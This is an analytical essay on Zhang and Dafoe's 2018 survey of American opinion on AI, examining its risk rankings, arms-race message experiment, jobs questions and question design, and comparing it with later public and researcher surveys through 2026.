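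Added together, the likelihoods respondents gave imply about eight such disasters within a decade, which is implausible. (Zhang and Dafoe say this assumes the risks are independent, but an expected total doesn't require that.) Besides the pull of the scale's middle option, Zhang and Dafoe suggest that people may think the world is in a worse state than it is. Either would inflate the estimates but might not change their ranking.

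Zhang and Dafoe offer two possible explanations for AI's low rank. The average American may not have seen AI as a major global risk, or Americans may have worried about advanced AI but expected the harm to come more than ten years later. The second would explain why a third of respondents expected high-level machine intelligence to turn out badly. But it would also mean that many people believed such machines could well arrive by 2028 and do their damage only afterwards.

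These readings may conflict less than they seem to, because the risk ranking uses average ratings, while the question on outcomes reports the share of people who gave each answer. About 35 percent of those who rated AI as a global risk said its impact would be severe or catastrophic, almost the same as the 34 percent who expected advanced AI to be harmful. Both the ranking and the answers on outcomes could result from about a third of Americans being worried.

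Question order may also matter. Respondents rated the global risks before they had read anything about AI. By the time they reached the questions on high-level machine intelligence, they had probably read descriptions of five AI governance challenges, and about half the respondents had also seen a warning from Elon Musk or Stephen Hawking.

Zhang and Dafoe also estimate the risk that people implicitly attached to high-level machine intelligence. If AI can cause a global catastrophe only once such machines exist, then dividing the 45 percent chance people gave to a catastrophe by the 54 percent chance they gave to the machines puts that risk at roughly 80 percent. But the survey described the AI risk as "widespread harm to humans, the economy, and the environment," which could include mass unemployment caused by much simpler systems. And if people thought advanced AI was 80 percent likely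 to bring disaster within the decade, far more than 34 percent should have expected it to be harmful.

### An arms race with China

One of the survey's experiments tested whether short news texts could change opinions on military AI. All respondents read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. The survey then randomly assigned them to four groups of about 500 people each.

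The control group read nothing more. The "nationalism" group read that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead, and saw a leaked memo that compared China's efforts to the Manhattan Project. The other two groups read the same paragraph about how a race could lead to catastrophic accidents, but with different quotations. In the "war risks" text, Musk called competition for AI superiority the most likely cause of a third world war. In the "common humanity" text, Hawking warned that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization, but added that researchers could create AI for the good of the world.

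All respondents then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this might make the arms race worse. The other was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

Only the war-risks text had a detectable effect, and only on investment. The share who agreed was 49 percent in the control group and 46 percent in the war-risks group. Disagreement differed more, at 14 and 20 percent. Zhang and Dafoe report the effect as a 27 percent decrease in agreement, but this does not mean that more than a quarter of supporters changed their minds.

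The 27 percent is a relative change in an average. Zhang and Dafoe coded the answers from −2 ("strongly disagree") to +2 ("strongly agree"). With "don't know" answers recoded, the toplines give an average of about 0.614 in the control group and 0.446 in the war-risks group:

(0.614 − 0.446) / 0.614 ≈ 27%

If the same answers are numbered from 1 to 5 instead, both averages go up by 3:

(3.614 − 3.446) / 3.614 ≈ 5%

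The opinions are the same in both calculations. Percentage changes make sense for quantities like money or weight, where zero means none, but the zero on an opinion scale is an arbitrary label. If the control group had averaged 0.1, the same shift would have been a fall of about 170 percent. It is clearer to say that the text lowered the average by 0.17 points, a small effect on a scale that spans four points.

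The difference may not even be real. By a rough calculation, it is about 2.4 standard errors, for a p-value near 0.016. The experiment compared three texts with the control group on two statements, and a Bonferroni correction for those six tests would require a p-value below about 0.008. The common-humanity group, which read the same paragraph about catastrophic accidents as the war-risks group, averaged 0.60, almost the same as the control group. If the war-risks text did have an effect, it must have come from the Musk quotation rather than the explanation of the danger.

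Zhang and Dafoe conclude that people who want to warn about an arms race need to explain the trade-off between military investment and cooperation. This is reasonable, but the experiment didn't test it, because none of the texts explained that trade-off.

Respondents didn't treat investment and cooperation as opposites. In the control group, 49 percent agreed with each statement, and across all four groups the correlation between the two answers was close to zero (−0.05). The statistical appendix from the Center for the Governance of AI shows a slightly stronger correlation in the war-risks group (−0.12) than in the control group (−0.06), but with groups this small the difference could easily be chance.

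A correlation near zero doesn't prove that people saw no conflict. Some respondents agree with almost any statement, which raises the correlation and could hide others who saw a trade-off and picked a side. Zhang and Dafoe write that 29 percent of those who favored cooperation also favored more military investment. This is hard to reconcile with their other results. If the two answers are nearly unrelated and almost half of all respondents favor investment, almost half of those who favor cooperation should too.

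Americans rated China's AI research more highly than their own country's. In another experiment, half the sample compared American AI research with that of other industrialized countries, and the other half did the same for China's. About 46 percent called American research above average or the best in the world, and 53 percent said the same of Chinese research. Around a quarter of each group didn't know. Among those who gave a rating, the shares were 60 percent for American research and 72 percent for Chinese research.

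They were also doubtful that the two countries would cooperate. Each respondent rated the chance of cooperation on three of five issues. They gave the highest chance, 48 percent, to cooperation on making AI safe and aligned with human values, and the lowest, 40 percent, to cooperation on preventing surveillance that violates civil liberties. Zhang and Dafoe attribute the low rating for surveillance to the two countries' different positions on human rights. But the rating for supporting workers who lose their jobs to automation, calculated from the survey's topline results, was also about 40 percent, and differences over human rights can't easily explain that rating.

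### Would automation create more jobs than it destroys?

Zhang and Dafoe's question about jobs continued a series of eight National Science Foundation surveys that had ended in 2003. Respondents said whether they agreed that automation and AI "will create more jobs than they will eliminate." Among those who saw the statement without a date, 27 percent agreed, 49 percent disagreed and 24 percent didn't know.

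Since 2003, agreement had fallen by 12 percentage points and "don't know" answers had risen by 18. Disagreement must therefore have fallen by about six points too, so Americans had become less sure rather than simply more pessimistic.

Even that may not be a real change in opinion, because the wording and the interview method had both changed since 2003. People may find it harder to judge how AI will affect jobs than how factory automation will. Online interviews may also produce more "don't know" answers than telephone ones, although Zhang and Dafoe note that studies of this effect have had conflicting results. The data are not enough to separate these explanations.

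Three other groups saw the same statement with a time limit of 10, 20 or 50 years. Between 21 and 22 percent of each agreed, and the differences among all four groups were small enough to be due to chance. Zhang and Dafoe find this puzzling, since AI should be able to take over more work as time passes. They suggest that people may expect a difficult decade, then a recovery as institutions adapt. A simpler possibility is that people paid little attention to the time limit, since each person saw only one version and the limit came at the end of the sentence. If the same people had answered for all three periods, as they did for high-level machine intelligence, they would have had to think about the difference.

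## What have later surveys found, and how far is this one a model?

The closest thing to a repeat of the 2018 survey took place in January and February 2023. YouGov interviewed 4,000 American adults, including 775 who had taken part in 2018, and the polling company Deltapoll surveyed ten European countries, with a final sample of 9,350. *Preliminary Survey Results* (Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues, 2023), a post by a team that included Zhang and Dafoe, reported the answers to one question, which was whether AI "requires careful management." Agreement in the United States had risen from 83 to 91 percent, and the share who "totally agree" from 52 to 71 percent.

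The 2019 report gives the earlier figure as 82 percent rather than 83 because of rounding. In the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B*, the web version of the 2018 questionnaire and its toplines, about 52.2 percent totally agreed and 30.4 percent tended to agree across the three wordings. These add up to 82.6, which rounds to 83, but rounding each part first gives 52 + 30 = 82.

The 84 percent agreement in 2018 with the version that named AI alone is a better baseline than either figure, because the 2023 statement also named AI alone. The table shows both baselines. The 2023 figure for disagreement comes from a list of polls kept by AI Impacts.

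| Answer | 2018, all three wordings | 2018, "AI" only | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totally agree | 52% | 54% | 71% |
| Tend to agree | 30% | 31% | 20% |
| Disagree | 6% | 4% | 3% |
| Don't know | 12% | 11% | about 6% |

Most of the rise in agreement matches a fall in "don't know." Among people who gave an opinion, agreement with the "AI" wording barely changed, from 95 to 97 percent, but the share who totally agreed rose from 60 to 76 percent.

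### What else could have raised agreement?

Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues acknowledge that the statement invites agreement. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever statement one reads, inflates the figures for both years, but it can't produce a rise if it stayed equally strong. It may still have contributed to the rise, because the interviews began less than two months after the release of ChatGPT, when many people who would once have said "don't know" may have felt able to answer. People with new, weak opinions are the most likely to acquiesce, though it is harder to see why they would "totally" agree.

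The researchers also removed respondents who failed both attention checks, whereas Zhang and Dafoe kept everyone in 2018. This made little difference in the United States. YouGov started with 4,095 people, and the researchers removed at most 95 of them. Even if none of those 95 had agreed, agreement would have been 89 percent instead of 91.

In Europe, the same rule removed 1,150 of 10,500 people. If half of them had agreed with the statement, keeping them would have lowered European agreement from 92 to about 87 percent, just below the 88 percent that Eurobarometer found in 2017. The filter could therefore account for the entire apparent rise in Europe. Any real rise had disappeared by 2025, when Eurobarometer found 84 percent agreement.

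In the 2023 post, the researchers promised a full report and a comparison of the 775 returning Americans' answers in each year. Neither seems to have appeared by December 2026. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), by two of the same researchers, still cites the preliminary post.

The comparison would be useful because differences between the same people's answers in two surveys can come only from changed answers, not from a change in who joined the panel. The Annenberg Public Policy Center made a similar comparison in 2026, interviewing 1,241 people twice, about four months apart. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country fell only from 42 to 39 percent. Yet the correlation between people's first and second answers was just 0.64, which means that many individuals must have changed their answers in directions that largely canceled out.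 Without the panel results, nobody can tell how much individual answers shifted in this way between the American surveys of 2018 and 2023.

### Do the people who build AI agree with the public?

In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers several of the questions from the 2018 survey. In September and October 2019 they emailed 3,030 people who had published at two leading conferences, and 524 (17 percent) completed at least part of the survey.

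The two groups disagreed most sharply about the military. On a scale from 0 ("no trust at all") to 3 ("a great deal"), researchers working in the United States gave the US military an average of 0.73, while the public had given it 1.56. Researchers most trusted scientific associations and intergovernmental research organizations, which both scored above 2. They shared the public's low opinion of Facebook, which ranked last among the American companies.

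The questions differed. Researchers had to imagine each organization "in a position to strongly shape the development and use of advanced AI," whereas the public had rated the military only on developing AI. This could matter because researchers' views of military work depend heavily on its purpose. In the same survey, 58 percent strongly opposed colleagues working on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 6 percent strongly opposed work on military logistics. Still, the gap in trust is more than a quarter of the scale, so wording alone probably can't explain it.

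Researchers also rated the 13 governance challenges. Like the public, they placed data privacy, surveillance and the safety of self-driving cars among the five most important. They also put critical AI systems failure in their top five and rated value alignment much lower than the public had, which reverses the public's puzzling order of the two. They gave their lowest rating, 1.77 out of 3, to the risks of competition between the United States and China, which the public had rated 2.52. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the wording was partly responsible, since a researcher might take the risk seriously but doubt that "tech companies and governments" could manage it.

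Because the researchers' ratings spread out much more than the public's, the question format can't be the only reason the public rated everything about equally. People who know the subject may find it easier to tell the problems apart.

### A much larger field

*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), an overview from the Center for the Governance of AI, draws on AI SHARE, a database that a Purdue University laboratory built with other universities. It holds 1,872 questions from 218 English-language studies conducted between 2014 and 2023. The number of new surveys has grown steadily.

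The 2018 survey used a better sampling method than many later surveys, though not the best. Of the 112 studies that the overview classifies by sampling method, 43 percent recruited people online without any quotas or adjustments. Another 39 percent, like the 2018 survey, made some effort to match their samples to the population, and 18 percent used probability samples.

Several later researchers also asked about "careful management." In April and May 2021, Matthew O'Shaughnessy and colleagues surveyed the American public and AI experts. Both groups were more likely to support government regulation of AI than to oppose it, but support was far lower than for careful management. For most specific applications, just under half of the public favored regulation. It would therefore be a mistake to cite the 82 or 91 percent support for careful management as support for new laws.

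The overview's main criticism is that few surveys repeat their questions. It names no dedicated long-running tracker of AI attitudes in the United States, whereas a German project surveyed 1,000 people a month between 2020 and 2024. Zhang and Dafoe's report could have been the first wave of an American tracker, but apart from the item on careful management, most of its questions have not been repeated in published surveys with the same wording and a similar sample.

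### What do Americans think now?

The best evidence on the direction of opinion is a question Pew has asked since 2021. In June 2026, 52 percent of Americans said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, and 9 percent said the reverse (Pew Research Center, 2026). Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, notes that the ratio of concerned to excited was about two to one in 2021. He also compares five recent surveys with different wordings, and each found more negative views than positive.

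In 2018, by contrast, 41 percent supported developing AI and 22 percent opposed it. Opinion has probably soured, since Pew's trend points that way. But these figures can't measure by how much, because a person can support developing AI and still be more concerned than excited about it.

Roser also excludes polls that use panels anyone can join, which would rule out the 2018 survey. He cites one such poll in which 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, whereas Pew found 3 percent with a random sample. Careless or insincere respondents can multiply the share giving a rare answer several times while barely changing the share giving a common one. In the 2018 survey, this casts more doubt on the 12 percent figure for people who expected advanced AI to be "extremely bad" than on the 82 percent figure for those who wanted careful management.

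Trust is even harder to compare. Pew Research Center's *Wave 187* (2026), the topline of a February survey, offers five levels of confidence, with "some" in the middle. The 2018 question had four, and Zhang and Dafoe counted the top two, "a great deal" and "a fair amount." The result depends on whether "some" confidence is closer to "a fair amount" or to "not too much":

| Confidence in | 2018 survey, to manage AI | Pew 2026, top two answers | Pew 2026, including "some" |
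|---|---|---|---|
| Federal government | 27% | 5% | 25% |
| Tech companies (Pew: "U.S. companies") | 42% | 8% | 33% |

It is unclear whether trust in the government has collapsed or hardly changed since 2018. Pew asked whether the government can regulate AI "effectively," while the 2018 question was about whether it would act in the public's best interests.

The ranking of the two institutions is more reliable than their scores. Companies scored somewhat higher than the government in 2018 and again in 2026, and the overview describes a similar result for the United States from an international survey in October 2022. Three surveys with different wordings are better evidence for the ranking than any one alone.

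*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop et al., 2026) found that the share of Americans with little or no confidence in government regulation of AI had risen from 62 to 67 percent since 2024. The parties moved in opposite directions, with the share rising from 54 to 74 percent among Democrats and falling from 70 to 61 percent among Republicans. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys, so many people may have been judging the president more than the government's ability to regulate AI.

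Both Pew's February survey and the 2018 survey found more people expecting harm than benefit, but the results don't form a trend because the questions differed. In Pew's survey, 40 percent expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 16 percent expected a positive one. In 2018, 34 percent expected high-level machine intelligence to be bad for humanity and about 27 percent expected it to be good. The 2018 question was about machines that did not yet exist, and it set no time limit.

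Questions about extinction differ even more. Roser reports that in a September 2026 poll by Quinnipiac University, 73 percent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In the 2018 survey, 12 percent chose "extremely bad, possibly human extinction" as the outcome they expected. People can worry about an outcome they don't expect, so most of the gap could come from the difference between the questions rather than a change in opinion.

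Newer surveys have improved on the 2018 format for asking about specific problems. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about 13 areas of life over two waves and let people say whether AI's effect would be positive or negative. For medical research, 57 percent expected a positive effect and 16 percent a negative one. For privacy and data security, 6 percent expected a positive effect and 69 percent a negative one. The 2018 survey didn't show this kind of contrast because respondents rated the problems nearly equal in importance.

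### A research question beside a campaigner's question

The AI Policy Institute, an American group that campaigns for stricter rules for AI, also worked with YouGov on several polls in 2023. The overview quotes one question from that July, in which voters were told that some policymakers want government regulation because companies will move too fast, while others want the industry to regulate itself because it knows more. Asked for their own view, 57 percent favored government regulation, 18 percent favored self-regulation, and 26 percent were unsure.

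This question is in some ways better than the 2018 item on careful management because it makes people choose between two real policies and gives a reason for each. The 2018 item offers a single statement that few would reject, with no argument against it. Both allowed a "don't know" answer, but twice as many people gave it when they had to weigh two arguments, which suggests that some of the 82 percent who agreed in 2018 held that view weakly.

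The institute's question has flaws too. Dreksler, Law and colleagues warn that an argument can sway answers if it is stronger or more appealing than its rival. The question also doesn't offer a mix of the two policies as an answer, although 70 percent of respondents in the 2022 international survey accepted regulation by industry and government together.

That month the institute also asked voters whether they agreed or disagreed that tech executives can't be trusted to regulate the AI industry themselves, and 82 percent agreed while 13 percent disagreed. The topic is slightly different, but the agree-or-disagree format probably explains much of the gap between this result and the 57 percent who preferred government regulation. A poll's sponsorship is a good reason to read its questions closely, but the same sponsor asked both a fairly balanced question and a leading one.

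The 57 percent was not obviously inflated either. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked in mid-2026 whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI, 68 percent said too little and 8 percent said too much.

The 2018 survey is strongest on disclosure. Readers need at least the question wording, and the institute has made enough of its wording public for the overview to quote and criticize it. Zhang and Dafoe also released raw counts, data and code, and filed their analysis plan in advance. Anyone who distrusts their handling of "don't know" answers can redo the calculations. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues later used the survey's answers to compare the public with researchers. A new survey would do well to copy this openness but replace the agree-or-disagree statements. It would also do well to ask people what they would give up for each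 goal, since the overview notes that surveys seldom present such trade-offs.

### Is the report neutral?

There is a reasonable case against treating the survey as a model. In their 2020 paper, Zhang and Dafoe write that understanding public opinion helps in "identifying opportunities to educate the public about AI's character, benefits, and risks." If a survey's designers see the public as people to educate, they may treat disagreement with experts as ignorance when it could reflect different values. Researchers' lower opinion of the military, for instance, isn't a fact the public has yet to learn.

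The arms-race experiment raises a similar concern. It tested which messages change people's minds, which a campaigner would want to know, and the 2019 report draws a lesson for people who want to warn about a race. The list of 13 challenges also favors one view of AI, because every item is a problem for companies and governments to manage and the list omits the harm that bad or excessive management could do.

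There are several replies to this objection. The sentence about education mentions benefits as well as risks. One of the arms-race texts was an argument for investing heavily to stay ahead of China, so the experiment didn't test only warnings. Zhang and Dafoe reported that most of the texts had no detectable effect, which a campaign would have little reason to publicize. Message experiments are also an ordinary scientific way to study how easily opinions change. Zhang and Dafoe recommend no policy in the 2019 report. They urge caution and confine themselves "to primarily reporting the results."

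The reply is convincing about how the findings were reported, but less so about the choice of questions. Publishing every question lets readers see that the list contains only problems, but it doesn't show how people would have answered a different list. The 2023 follow-up is also less restrained than the original. It concludes that developers and policymakers need to work out what regulation or management would meet the "demands of this public consensus," although respondents had agreed only that AI requires careful management.
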